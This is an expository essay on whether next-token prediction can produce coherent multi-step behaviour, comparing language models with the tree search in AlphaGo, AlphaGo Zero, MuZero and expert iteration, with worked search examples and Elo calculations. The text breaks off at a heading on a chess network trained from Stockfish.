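# Can next-token prediction produce coherent multi-step behaviour? The comparison with search in chess and Go

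## The argument and what its terms mean

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a piece of text roughly as long as a word, as Boris the Brave's *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) explains. Developers first train the model on next-token prediction using recorded text, a stage called pre-training. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The model then writes by autoregressive generation, which repeats two steps. The network runs once from input to output (a forward pass, which takes a fixed amount of computation), then a program picks one token from the resulting probabilities and appends it to the input for the next run.

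People have long disputed whether next-token prediction can produce coherent behaviour over many steps, such as a proof, a working program or a story whose ending fits its beginning. The usual comparison is with programs that play board games. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016, contained a network trained on records of expert games to predict the next move, but it did not rely on that network alone. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of network: a policy network, which gives a probability for each possible move in a board position, and a value network, which estimates the game's outcome from a position. AlphaGo combined them with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of the game, concentrating on the promising ones.

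In its strongest form, the argument from Go to language models runs like this:

1. In a sequential task, the right step often depends on what comes after it.
2. Developers train a next-token predictor one step at a time, and it produces its output one step at a time.
3. In Go, predicting the next expert move was not enough. AlphaGo needed tree search.
4. So next-token prediction alone will not yield coherent multi-step behaviour.

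The argument concerns steps that look no better than the alternatives, or look worse, until later steps are taken. Someone who accepts it can still agree that language models write fluent sentences.

A chess position illustrates premise 1. White has a king on g1, a queen on d4, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on a2, a rook on c8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White is to move. The quickest win starts with the queen moving to d8, giving check. Black's only legal reply is to take the queen with the rook. White's rook then captures on d8, which is checkmate because Black's own pawns block the king's escape. Anyone who looked only one move ahead would think White had lost a queen for nothing.

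An example in prose is a five-sentence story that begins with a baker hiding the spare key to her shop in a flour tin. In the last sentence, set years later, her grandson empties the tin to bake one final loaf and finds the key. A flour tin is an odd place to hide a key, and it suits the story only because of this ending.

Solid evidence supports premise 3. MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook's AI Researchers Built a Game-Changing Go Engine* covers Darkforest, a move-predicting network from Facebook. When its designers added search, the combined engine beat the network alone about 90% of the time. Game programmers usually express such gaps in Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score. If the stronger player is d points ahead, that player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a lead of 100 points means about 64% and a score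 of 90% means a lead of about 380. Ratings from different pools of players are not comparable, so this lead measures how much stronger the engine is with search than without it, but not how strong it is against humans.

### Who has argued it, and who has answered

The argument appears mostly in fragments, often in comment threads. In one online exchange about what plain pattern-learning can do in games, a commenter said that you still can't train a straightforward network on winning and losing chess moves and have it generate winning moves, and cited tree search as a major component of AlphaGo. A reply quoted the AlphaGo paper's result that a policy network using no search won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Someone later conceded that a network could learn to play chess to some extent by classification alone, and guessed that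 only scale and a few tweaks had changed since the 1950s.

The reply slightly overstated its evidence. It treated the 85% as the score of a network trained only to predict the next professional move, but the network with that score had also trained by playing earlier versions of itself, with a reward for winning. The reply also quoted the finding that AlphaGo "without rollouts" still beat every other Go program, but that version did search. The version left out only the fast simulated games that helped the full program judge positions. The exchange therefore weakens the idea that a network is helpless without search, but shows much less about what a network can do by predicting recorded moves.

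In a 2023 post about the stories ChatGPT writes, Bill Benzon responded to Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, who had explained ChatGPT as a system that continues text in a statistically sensible way without a global plan. Benzon had collected stories that fell into five segments: an opening situation, a disturbance, a plan, its execution and a celebration. He thought this trajectory was already in place when the model wrote "Once upon a time". He compared the model to a jazz soloist who does not know which notes come next but knows how many choruses are left. He meant a loose plan that fixes conditions the story must meet and leaves the words open, and he warned that the idea might be flat wrong.

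Several readers answered that the model has nowhere to keep a plan. Its output depends only on the tokens so far, so if it has a plan at "Once upon a", it has to form that plan again at "Once upon a time". One of them proposed a test in which ChatGPT thinks of a number and keeps it secret. Another applied the same reasoning to AlphaGo, which plays a given position equally well regardless of the moves that led to it. On this view, if AlphaGo has a plan, the plan is contained in the board position.

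Another reader pointed to the network's activations, the intermediate results of its computation. This seems to better describe how transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT, work. A transformer's activations at earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, and its computation at later tokens uses them. The network could therefore carry a plan forward in its activations, even though anyone with the same text and network could recompute it.

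One weakness in Benzon's evidence is that a writer who has only the beginning of a story will write a middle next, with or without any idea of the ending. One commenter asked what would happen if a person wrote the first half of such a story and the model finished it in the usual shape. The model could hardly have planned the first half. Others noted that ChatGPT had also been trained on human feedback about whole answers, so it is a poor example of pure next-token prediction. One reply pointed out that choosing each word with the right probability given the earlier words is mathematically equivalent to drawing a whole text from the distribution of texts, so an exact predictor's choices already take account of what tends to follow.

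In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander disputes the inference from how a system learned to what it does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. Alexander places the brain's own learning between evolution and what a person is thinking. According to the theory of predictive coding, much of that learning consists of predicting the next sensory input, which he considers closely analogous to next-token prediction. If the model is "just a next-token predictor", its human critics can be described in a very similar way.

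Alexander's example comes from researchers at Anthropic, who examined how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network tracks its position in the line with helix-shaped structures in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating them. This is nothing like a table of which token tends to follow which, but the task is mostly counting characters. The essay shows that a simple objective can produce elaborate mechanisms, but leaves open whether any of them concern events many steps away.

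AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a reason why next-token prediction might produce coherent multi-step behaviour. A weak model can guess that "fever" follows "cough" because the words often appear together. But to complete the case notes of a bat farmer with an unfamiliar illness more and more accurately, a model at some point needs something like a theory of the disease. This argument is about what training pushes models towards, and how far a given network has moved in that direction is an empirical question.

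### Four meanings of "next-token prediction alone"

Some of the disagreement is about what "next-token predictor" means. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that had only been pre-trained. The model continued the sentence with invented political history. Today's assistants answer the question because developers also train them to follow instructions and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own output. Piper concludes that these assistants are not simply next-token predictors. A reader objected that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, since the later training only shifts the probabilities. Both could be right, because Piper was referring to how the models are trained and the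 reader to the form of their output.

People use the phrase "next-token prediction alone" in several senses, four of which matter here. The base version of GPT-2 fits all of them, but other systems fit only some.

One is the training objective, which is to make the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) as large as possible over recorded text, where xₜ is the token at place t and p is the probability the network gives it. The earlier tokens come from the recorded text, not from the model's own guesses, which is called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, complain that the popular criticism fails to separate teacher forcing, which belongs to training, from autoregression, in which a model in use takes its own earlier output as input. They are more worried about teacher forcing. It shows the model part of the correct answer while the model learns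 to produce the rest, and they expect this to do harm in what they call lookahead tasks, which require implicitly planning a later token before an earlier one.

A system can get its abilities from training on next-token prediction without generating tokens itself. *Planning in LLMs*, a forum post that discusses the AlphaGo papers with language models in mind, mentions one such system, the reward model. To make one, developers take a pre-trained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and train it to score other models' answers.

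People also use "next-token prediction" to mean producing output one token at a time. A system that produces output in sequence can still search and can learn without human examples. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, played one move at a time like every Go player, but it never trained on human games. It learned entirely by reinforcement learning against itself, and it searched before each move. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, suggests that token-by-token output may hold models back. It also cites evidence that a single internal pattern in a network can represent a unit longer than a token, such as a person, and concludes that the models are "actively planning ahead". That doesn't follow, because a network may well have one internal pattern for a person's full name and still never choose a word for the sake of a later sentence.

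A program can have lookahead and deliberation without reinforcement learning. The simplest Monte Carlo tree search program has no training of any kind and, as IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* describes it, needs only the rules. It still plays out many games before it commits to a move.

Finally, "alone" can mean that the system answers without deliberating first. The AlphaGo network that beat Pachi was alone in this sense because it chose each move in a single forward pass, although its training had included reinforcement learning. A chat assistant that replies without first writing out its working is alone in much the same sense.

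This matters because premises 2 and 3 are about different things. Premise 2 is about the objective and the form of the output, while premise 3 is about deliberation, since tree search added computation to each of AlphaGo's moves without changing the objective of the network that proposed them. *Planning in LLMs* points out that the finished AlphaGo used the network that had learned only from human games. Its designers found that this network worked better inside the search than the one trained with reinforcement learning, presumably because humans consider a more varied set of good moves. Go therefore directly supports the conclusion only if "alone" means "without deliberation". The stronger conclusion, that the objective itself cannot produce networks fit for long tasks, needs other evidence.

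### Coherence, lookahead, search and planning

A finished sequence is coherent if its steps fit together and lead to a result. White's three-move combination (counting Black's reply) is coherent, and so is a story in which a key hidden at the start is found at the end. Coherence doesn't depend on how the sequence was produced, so White's combination would be coherent even if the player had copied the queen move from a book of puzzles.

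Lookahead means using information about specific future steps to choose the present one. A chess player looks ahead when they move the queen to d8 because their rook will recapture there. A storyteller looks ahead when they put the key in the flour tin because somebody will be baking in the last scene. But a chess player could make the same move without considering the recapture, by following a learned rule of thumb such as "when the king is stuck behind its pawns and one rook guards the back row, offer the queen there". We can't tell from one good move whether the player looked ahead, so researchers test networks on unfamiliar positions or examine their internal workings.

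Search is lookahead in which a system generates several continuations and compares them. In chess, White might look a few moves past a queen check, a quiet pawn move and a rook move, then choose the check because it ends in mate. A writer might draft three endings, pick the best and change the first sentence to suit it. Lookahead can also happen without comparing alternatives, as when White sees one line that works and never considers another.

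Planning, the loosest of these terms, here means choosing an outcome and arranging several steps to bring it about, so that the arrangement guides what comes later. With the white rook starting on a1, a player would be planning if they decided to aim for mate on the back row, moved the rook to d1 and kept it there until they could give mate. A writer who outlines five scenes before writing the first sentence is also planning. A player or writer can find a plan by search or recall one from experience, and can revise it at every step. The definition requires that something about the intended ending influence the steps towards it. The readers who told Benzon that ChatGPT had nowhere to store a plan were asking for a separate memory, which the definition does not require.

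### Moves and tokens

The comparison between Go and text rests on a close technical similarity. For a given position, AlphaGo's policy network computes a score for each point on the 19 × 19 board. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. A language model does the same with its vocabulary, so "d8" and "flour" are both options with a probability attached. *Planning in LLMs* adds that both systems are trained to predict the choice a human made next, and it extends the parallel to the later stages. AlphaGo's designers trained a copy of the policy network on a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, much as developers tune chat models on ratings, and the value network corresponds to the reward model. The paper asks whether people who say that language models simply predict the next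 token would say the same of AlphaGo.

The post also makes an argument that bears on premise 2, using a standard toy problem called Mountain Car. An underpowered car sits in a valley and can get over the hill on its right only by first backing up the slope on its left to gain momentum. A system that chose each action only for its immediate progress would drive right and get stuck. A network that imitates an expert driver goes left because the expert did. Training on one step at a time therefore does not mean training for short-sighted steps, provided that the people who produced the record looked further ahead. Strong players' games contain queen sacrifices like the one on d8, and a network that predicts those games well has to give such moves some probability. The toy problem does not show whether the network can recognise them in positions unlike any in the records, which is a harder question.

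The likeness does not extend to search. The simplest form of tree search repeatedly plays random legal moves for both sides until one wins, and IEEE Spectrum notes that it can work without any knowledge of which positions are desirable. This is possible in Go because the rules determine which moves are legal, how each move changes the board and who has won. A story has no such rules to determine which sentences may follow the one about the flour tin or whether the finished story succeeds. A program that searched through continuations would have to get them from a language model and have another model, or a person, judge them. Mistakes in the continuations and in the judging would both affect the program's choice.

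A commenter under *Planning in LLMs* applied this to learning. AlphaZero, the version of the program that also plays chess, improves by searching a perfect simulator. Go consists entirely of its tree of possible games, so more computation provides more data. MuZero, a later system, learns its own model of the game and may get a rule wrong until real games correct it. A language model that learned from scratch on another language model's verdicts would have neither a perfect simulator nor real games to correct it, and the commenter expected it to drift towards gibberish that scored well.

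A good next sentence may also depend on facts about the world or the reader that aren't on the page, whereas a Go board shows both players almost everything that bears on the next move. A Go player also faces an opponent looking for the one mistake that loses, while most writing leaves more room for error. In the chess position, only one move forces mate in two, but the baker could have used a tea caddy with only a small change to the ending.

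These differences make AlphaGo's remedy hard to carry over to language, but they also weaken the reason for thinking that language needs it. Even so, Google DeepMind (2026) writes that its latest Gemini models already use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and that it hopes to combine Gemini's models of the world with AlphaGo's methods of search and planning. The prospects are best where text can be checked automatically, as with computer programs that can be run against tests and formal proofs that software can verify.

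## What tree search does in AlphaGo and its successors

Premise 3 depends on what tree search added to AlphaGo's networks. A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer could search every continuation. (The figures for chess are about 35 and 80.) Silver and colleagues used AlphaGo's two networks to make the search smaller. The policy network gives most legal moves almost no probability, so the program considers only a few moves in each position. The value network estimates how good a position is, so the program doesn't have to follow each line to the end of the game. In its 2015 match against Fan Hui, the European champion, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than the chess computer Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov.

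### One simulation, step by step

The program builds a tree with the current position at its root. Each branch is a legal move that leads to a new position. For every move in the tree, the program stores three numbers: the prior P, the probability that the policy network gives the move; the visit count N, the number of times the program has tried the move; and the value estimate Q, the average evaluation of the positions the program has reached through the move.

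The tree grows through simulations, each of which has four steps:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest score until it leaves the part of the tree it has already built. The score is Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N). Total visits are the visits so far to all the moves available in that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.
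2. Expansion. The program adds the position it has reached to the tree and runs the policy network on it once. The network's output supplies the priors for the moves available there. (The 2016 program waited until simulations had reached a position often enough before adding it.)
3. Evaluation. The program estimates how good the new position is. The 2016 program took the average of two estimates. One came from the value network and the other from a quick game, played from that position to the end by a small move predictor that was much faster than the policy network and much less accurate. AlphaGo Zero uses only its network.
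4. Backup. The program goes back along the path to the root. It adds one to the visit count of every move on the path and includes the new evaluation in each move's average. Whatever is good for one player is equally bad for the other, so the evaluation changes sign at every step.

The second part of the score is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves that the network rates as probable and the program has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as a move is visited more, so after many simulations the choice depends mainly on Q. At the end the program plays the move with the most visits. Choosing the move with the highest average would be risky, because a single evaluation that was too high can produce a high average, whereas a move collects many visits only if its average stays high as the search continues.

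Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B. The policy network gives A a prior of 0.8 and B a prior of 0.2, but A is the worse move. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, A is worth −0.2 and B is worth +0.4, which correspond to winning chances of 40% and 70%. For simplicity, every evaluation returns exactly these values, c is 1, and an unvisited move has a Q of 0. At the first simulation, the total visit count is treated as 1, because a total of 0 would make both scores zero.

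| Simulation | Total visits so far | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (counted as 1) | 0.80 | 0.20 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | A |
| 3 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.28 | B |
| 4 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.57 | B |
| 5 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.53 | B |
| 6 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.51 | B |
| 7 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.50 | B |
| 8 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.49 | A |

A and B tie at the second simulation. The search picks A here, but picking B would lead to the same final counts. A gets three visits and B gets five, so their visit shares are 0.375 and 0.625, compared with priors of 0.8 and 0.2. The program therefore plays B, which its policy network had ranked second.

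The last simulation goes back to A because A's bonus grew while the program was exploring B. These return visits hardly matter in a long search. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move in training, and after that many, A would have about 50 visits, or 3% of the total.

### How the 2016 program learned

DeepMind trained the networks of the AlphaGo described in the 2016 paper in three stages, none of which involved tree search. Only later programs learned by imitating their own search.

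The designers first trained a 13-layer policy network on 30 million positions from human games played online on the KGS Go Server. On positions held out of training, the network's top choice matched the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

They then made a copy of this network and had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Both sides chose their moves directly from their networks' probabilities. Training raised the probability of every move the copy made in games it won and lowered the probability of every move it made in games it lost. After this training, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network.

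In the last stage, the copy played against itself, and the designers trained the value network to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each taken from a different game. They had first trained it on complete human games, in which consecutive positions differ by a single stone but share a result, and the network memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. With one position per game, both errors were about 0.23.

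The networks were added to the tree search, which the program used for playing, only after they had been trained. The search results were not used to train them further. The version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 was a partial exception, because its value network learned from the results of fast games that the full program played against itself.

### AlphaGo Zero puts the search inside the training

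AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs: p, a probability for every move, and v, an estimate of the result. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), started it from random weights and trained it in a loop:

1. The best version so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations before every move. This takes about 0.4 seconds a move.
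2. For each position, the program stores the visit shares of the moves, written π. When the game is over it also stores the result z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
3. The training procedure draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network so that p comes closer to π and v comes closer to z.
4. The new network, combined with search, plays 400 games against the best version so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the job of generating games.

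In practice these steps run at the same time on different machines. The quantity that the training procedure makes as small as possible, called the loss, is

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + k‖θ‖²

where a runs over the legal moves. The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares. The third discourages large values among the network's parameters θ, to stop it from memorising its data, and k is a small constant.

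In the example with two moves, the cross-entropy is 1.09 when the network's probabilities for A and B are 0.8 and 0.2. It falls to 0.66, the lowest possible value, when they are 0.375 and 0.625. If training brings the network to exactly those probabilities, they become the priors for the next search of the same position. Eight more simulations then give A one visit and B seven. After training on that result, the network would start a third search with priors of 0.125 and 0.875, and all eight visits would go to B. Because each search starts from the result of the one before, the same amount of computation gives B more visits each time.

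The third round also shows how an error can persist. A move that gets no visits gets a target of zero, so if the program's estimate of A was wrong, it might never be corrected. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of a quarter, so that the search can try any move.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. An earlier program, AlphaGo Master, which beat leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, used the same training algorithm but started from a network that had learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero was the first of DeepMind's Go programs to use the algorithm without human games, and DeepMind first described the algorithm in the AlphaGo Zero paper.

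The same approach worked in other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which kept the loss and the visit-count targets but changed v to an expected result, to allow for draws. It also dropped the 400-game test, so the latest network always generated the games. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. It searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

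### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber, a group in London, found the same loop independently and called it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). The "expert" is a slow, strong tree search, and the "apprentice" is a network that learns to predict what the expert would do. The apprentice then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger. Their first version, which had only a policy network, came out after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before it was published.

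The experiments used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, on a small 9 × 9 board. They measured each half of the loop separately. For the step from search to network, one network was trained on the move that the search chose and another on the visit shares. Both failed to predict the search's choice about 47% of the time, but the network trained on visit shares was stronger by about 50 Elo points. Visit shares show how close the alternatives were, so training on them penalises confusing two nearly equal moves less than making a serious mistake. With more data, this network, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from.

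Anthony and colleagues used the network's probabilities to guide the search. The guided search won 97% of its games against an unguided search with the same number of simulations. Running the network doubled the time each simulation took, but the extra time explains little of the gain, because an unguided search with twice as many simulations scored only 56% against the original.

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues mention earlier work that trained a network to play Atari video games by imitating a tree search. That search never used the network, so it never got stronger and the network's target stayed fixed. AlphaGo Zero's loop needs the network to learn from the search and the search to use the network. In reinforcement learning theory, this loop is a form of policy iteration, which alternates between estimating how well the current way of playing does and using those estimates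 to find a better one.

### Where the improvement comes from

The commenter under *Planning in LLMs* who pointed out that Go gives a program a perfect simulator thought the main question about any program that trains on its own output was "where does improvement come from?" According to the comment, a system can improve by acquiring new data, or by using computation to work out what is implicit in what it has already learned and then learning to reach the answer faster. In Go the two coincide, because a program that follows an unexamined line of play learns a new fact about the game.

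Suppose, in the chess position where White gives up the queen on d8, that the network gives the queen move a prior of 10%. It rates White's chances at −0.5 after the check and at −0.9 after Black takes the queen. The first two simulations through the queen move return these values, so the move's average is −0.7. The third can continue with the rook capturing on d8, which is checkmate, so the program scores it as +1 under the rules without using the network's estimate. The average rises to −0.13, and it reaches +0.66 after ten simulations if all the later ones end in the same mate. The network was wrong about both positions, and the program corrected it without human advice or recorded games.

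How soon the third visit comes depends on the prior. If c is 1 and all White's other moves look even, it comes after about 500 simulations when the prior is 10% and after about 1,900 when it is 5%. A network that has learned to give such sacrifices twice the probability therefore lets the search find the mate in roughly a quarter as many simulations, even if its evaluations are still wrong.

Most simulations in Go stop long before the end of the game, so they return the network's estimate of who will win. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, explains how these estimates become reliable in an interview with Dwarkesh Podcast (*Eric Jang*, 2026). It is easy to tell who is winning when the board is nearly full, and a network can learn this from finished games. As the program plays more games, search extends these judgements to earlier positions, and the network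 learns to judge the middle of the game last. Early in training from scratch, the program mainly learns who wins from which positions, and its choice of moves improves later.

Search can also make a network worse. Jang agrees, when his interviewer asks, that search is only a heuristic and isn't guaranteed to find a better move, although he first describes it as doing so every time. It depends on accurate evaluations and enough simulations. In the two-move example, if the network's evaluations of A and B were reversed, all eight simulations would go to A, and training would then teach the network to always choose A, the worse move. Jang's own example is a program that resigns lost games so early that it no longer trains on late positions and becomes bad at evaluating them. These errors then spread back through the tree and affect its choice of moves. He suggests playing a tenth of the games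 to the end. AlphaGo Zero did this too, but the stated reason was to check how often it resigned games it could have won.

### A target for every move

Jang also compares search with learning from results alone. In the second stage of the 2016 training, the only information about a game was who had won, and the procedure applied that result to every move, which makes it hard to tell which moves deserve the credit. Jang imagines two equally good players who play 100 games of 300 moves each. One of them wins 51, and the only real difference is a single better move in one game. Of the 30,000 moves, a network could learn something new only from that one, and the results don't show which move it was. A score of 51 to 49 could also easily come from luck.

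AlphaGo Zero's search gives each position its own training target, the visit shares. This target doesn't depend on who won, so the moves of a lost game are as useful for training as those of a won game. Jang likens this to DAgger, a robotics method in which an expert corrects a learner in the situations the learner gets into. If a self-driving car has drifted to the side of the road, the expert can show it how to steer from there without working out which earlier mistake caused the drift. The final result of the game is used only as the training target for v.

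Anthony and colleagues tested this difference directly. Starting from the same Hex network, they trained some copies by expert iteration and others by the method used in the second stage of the 2016 program. Expert iteration produced stronger networks sooner and improved steadily in all five runs. Anthony and colleagues measured training time by the number of network evaluations, which leaves out the random games that their search also played, so the comparison probably favours expert iteration somewhat. Searching to produce the training targets was also orders of magnitude slower than training the network, and it took up most of the program's running time.

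For a language model, the equivalent would be a better next token at each position in an answer. Jang thinks it is still an open question whether anything like this search can provide one, since text has far more possible continuations than Go.

### The player that the network predicts

Premise 3, that predicting expert moves was not enough in Go, fairly describes the 2016 program. But AlphaGo Zero's network also predicts the next move. Silver and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2017 paper that "a neural network is trained to predict AlphaGo's own move selections" and the winner of its games. The loss term that trains p is the one developers use to pre-train language models, except that the target, π, can be spread over several moves. If π puts all its weight on one move, the term becomes −log p for that move, as it does for the next token in a text.

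An experiment in the same paper comes close to isolating what changed. The researchers trained a second network with the same architecture and loss on human games from the KGS server, setting π to 1 for the move the human had played. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, yet when both played with search, AlphaGo Zero was stronger within the first 24 hours of its training. The comparison isn't exact, because the two networks also learned to judge positions using different games, and the researchers gave that part of the loss much less weight for the human-trained network. Still, both networks learned by predicting the next move, with AlphaGo Zero's predicting the moves of a program that ran 1,600 simulations before each one, rather than those of human players.

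AlphaGo shows that predicting the moves of the available human players was not enough to reach the level DeepMind wanted. It doesn't show that next-move prediction is the wrong objective for a game in which moves depend on what follows. There were no records of a stronger player to learn from, so DeepMind used search to create such a player. AlphaGo Zero also kept searching during its matches, so their results don't show how much of the search's strength the network itself had learned.

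## How strong the trained network is with search switched off

Researchers can separate the trained network's contribution from the search's by removing the search and having the program play the move to which the network assigns the highest probability. Several groups have done this, first in Go and later in chess.

### Go networks that learned only from human games

The AlphaGo network that won 85% of its games against Pachi had learned from self-play as well as human games. Tian and Zhu (2016), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, trained Facebook's Darkforest and two later versions entirely on human games. The strongest version, darkfores2, won 72.6% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations a move. The best earlier network of this kind had won 11%.

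Darkfores2 also played ranked games on the KGS server, where it held a stable rank of 3 dan. Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu, for beginners, up to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan to 7 dan; professionals are ranked separately. A 3-dan player is an advanced amateur but well short of professional strength. With search, at 75,000 simulations a move, the same network held 5 dan.

Tian and Zhu trained darkfores2 to predict three moves at a time rather than just the next one: its own next move, the opponent's reply and its own answer to that. During play, the program used only the first prediction. In a separate comparison, networks trained to predict two or three moves scored 10 to 15 percentage points higher against a weaker setting of Pachi than networks trained to predict one, although they were hardly any better at predicting the next move. Average accuracy is a poor guide to strength because a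 player can match most of an expert's moves and still lose by getting one or two critical moves wrong.

The networks played well across the whole board, but their typical failures were tactical, and they sometimes lost a large group of stones in a local fight. They also occasionally lost stones in a ladder, in which one player chases a group across the board until it reaches the edge and is captured. Ladders are rare in recorded games, and Tian and Zhu added a small search module to handle them, so their program did use a little search.

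### The network inside AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search instead of from human games. In their 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues tested a larger version, trained for about 40 days, in a rating tournament with and without search. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, reached an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 with search.

By the expected-score formula, 1 / (1 + 10^5.325), this gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the same network with search. Nobody measures such a gap by playing the two directly, because one side would win every game. The ratings come from chains of results, in which the strongest program usually beats a second player, the second beats a third, and so on. If each player scored 90% against the next, it would take between five and six steps to cover 2,130 points,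 and the errors in the steps would add up. An overall error of 200 points either way would change the odds to 1 in 67,000 or 1 in 670,000.

Elo also assumes that strength is transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C by even more. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, calls this the system's central limitation and notes that the ratings would be meaningless for rock-paper-scissors. A gap of 2,130 points is best read as a sign that the program with search would win practically every game.

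### Whether that counts as good

In an online discussion of AlphaZero, someone asked whether its network would play like a professional, an amateur or a child with search turned off. One person concluded that it was at or close to professional level, because in Go AlphaGo Zero's network alone was rated only about 100 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the professional Fan Hui 5–0 and had a rating of 3,144. Another put the network at the level of an International Master, called that a good amateur, and said that more than a thousand players were better. Someone else objected that fewer than 3,000 of over 500,000 rated chess players hold that title and that International Masters can charge for lessons.

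The disagreement was partly about the word "amateur" and partly the result of mixing two games, since International Master is a chess title. For Go, "close to professional" is a reasonable reading. A rating gap of 89 points means the network alone should score about 37% against AlphaGo Fan, which used a large distributed search. The evidence is indirect, though, because it relies on a rating against other programs and a short match between one of those programs and one professional. Nobody in the discussion had a measurement for chess.

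In a later argument about MuZero, the successor that learns its own model of the game, one commenter claimed that a network could match the strength of tree search without any planning. On this view, the network provides almost all the playing strength, and search just corrects an occasional oversight. Another replied that AlphaGo Zero's network was not very strong without search, and that removing search from MuZero on a 9 × 9 Go board left it weaker than a program that plays like a strong amateur.

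The second commenter was citing *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), in which Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues trained MuZero with 150 simulations a move and tested it against Pachi with 10,000 evaluations a move. MuZero won 72% of its games with search. A version trained the same way but tested without search won 40%, a difference of about 230 Elo points. The reply was therefore correct that the network alone was weaker than Pachi, and on this evidence it was not "just as strong" as the network with search.

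The experiment may somewhat exaggerate the loss in strength. The version without search chose its moves at random, weighted by the network's probabilities, so it sometimes played a move to which the network had given a low probability. A program that always played the most likely move would probably have done better.

Go was also one of only two tasks, of the eight in the study, that depended heavily on search at test time. The other was swinging a jointed pendulum upright. Across the eight tasks, the median score without search at test time was 90% of the full score. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that one wrong push can make unsolvable, MuZero solved 97% of the levels with search and 85% without. Search mattered more during training. A version that looked just one step ahead when it computed its training targets, and never used a deeper search to choose moves, had a median score of 47%.

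This helps explain the statement in the original MuZero paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), that "model-free" algorithms are far from the state of the art in chess and Go. These algorithms learn without a model of the game to plan with. Hamrick and colleagues show that a network that learned from search can be much stronger than they are, even when it plays without search.

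### Exchanging search for training

The first commenter also cited Jones's work on Hex, which used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Every network learned from a search of 64 positions a move. Jones then took snapshots of the networks trained on the largest board and varied the search used in play from 512 positions down to one, which amounts to using the network alone.

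For every tenfold increase in training computation, the program could play equally well with a search about one-fifteenth the size. A network with 100 times as much training could therefore match, without searching, a less trained network that searched about 225 positions. This surprised Jones, who had expected that improving play through search would take much less computation than improving it through training. As an explanation, Jones suggests that a search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in every position that might arise.

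The result supports the idea that more training can replace search during play, at least in Hex. It doesn't show that search is unnecessary for learning, because all the networks had learned from search. A 9 × 9 Hex board is also small enough for the best programs to play perfectly, and the computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each added row and column. If the trade-off in Hex also held in Go, replacing a search of 1,600 simulations would take about 500 times as much training, but the trade-off could be very different in a larger game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that strength also grows predictably with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but it cites only the Hex result for the trade-off between training and search.

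### A chess network that learned from Stockfish

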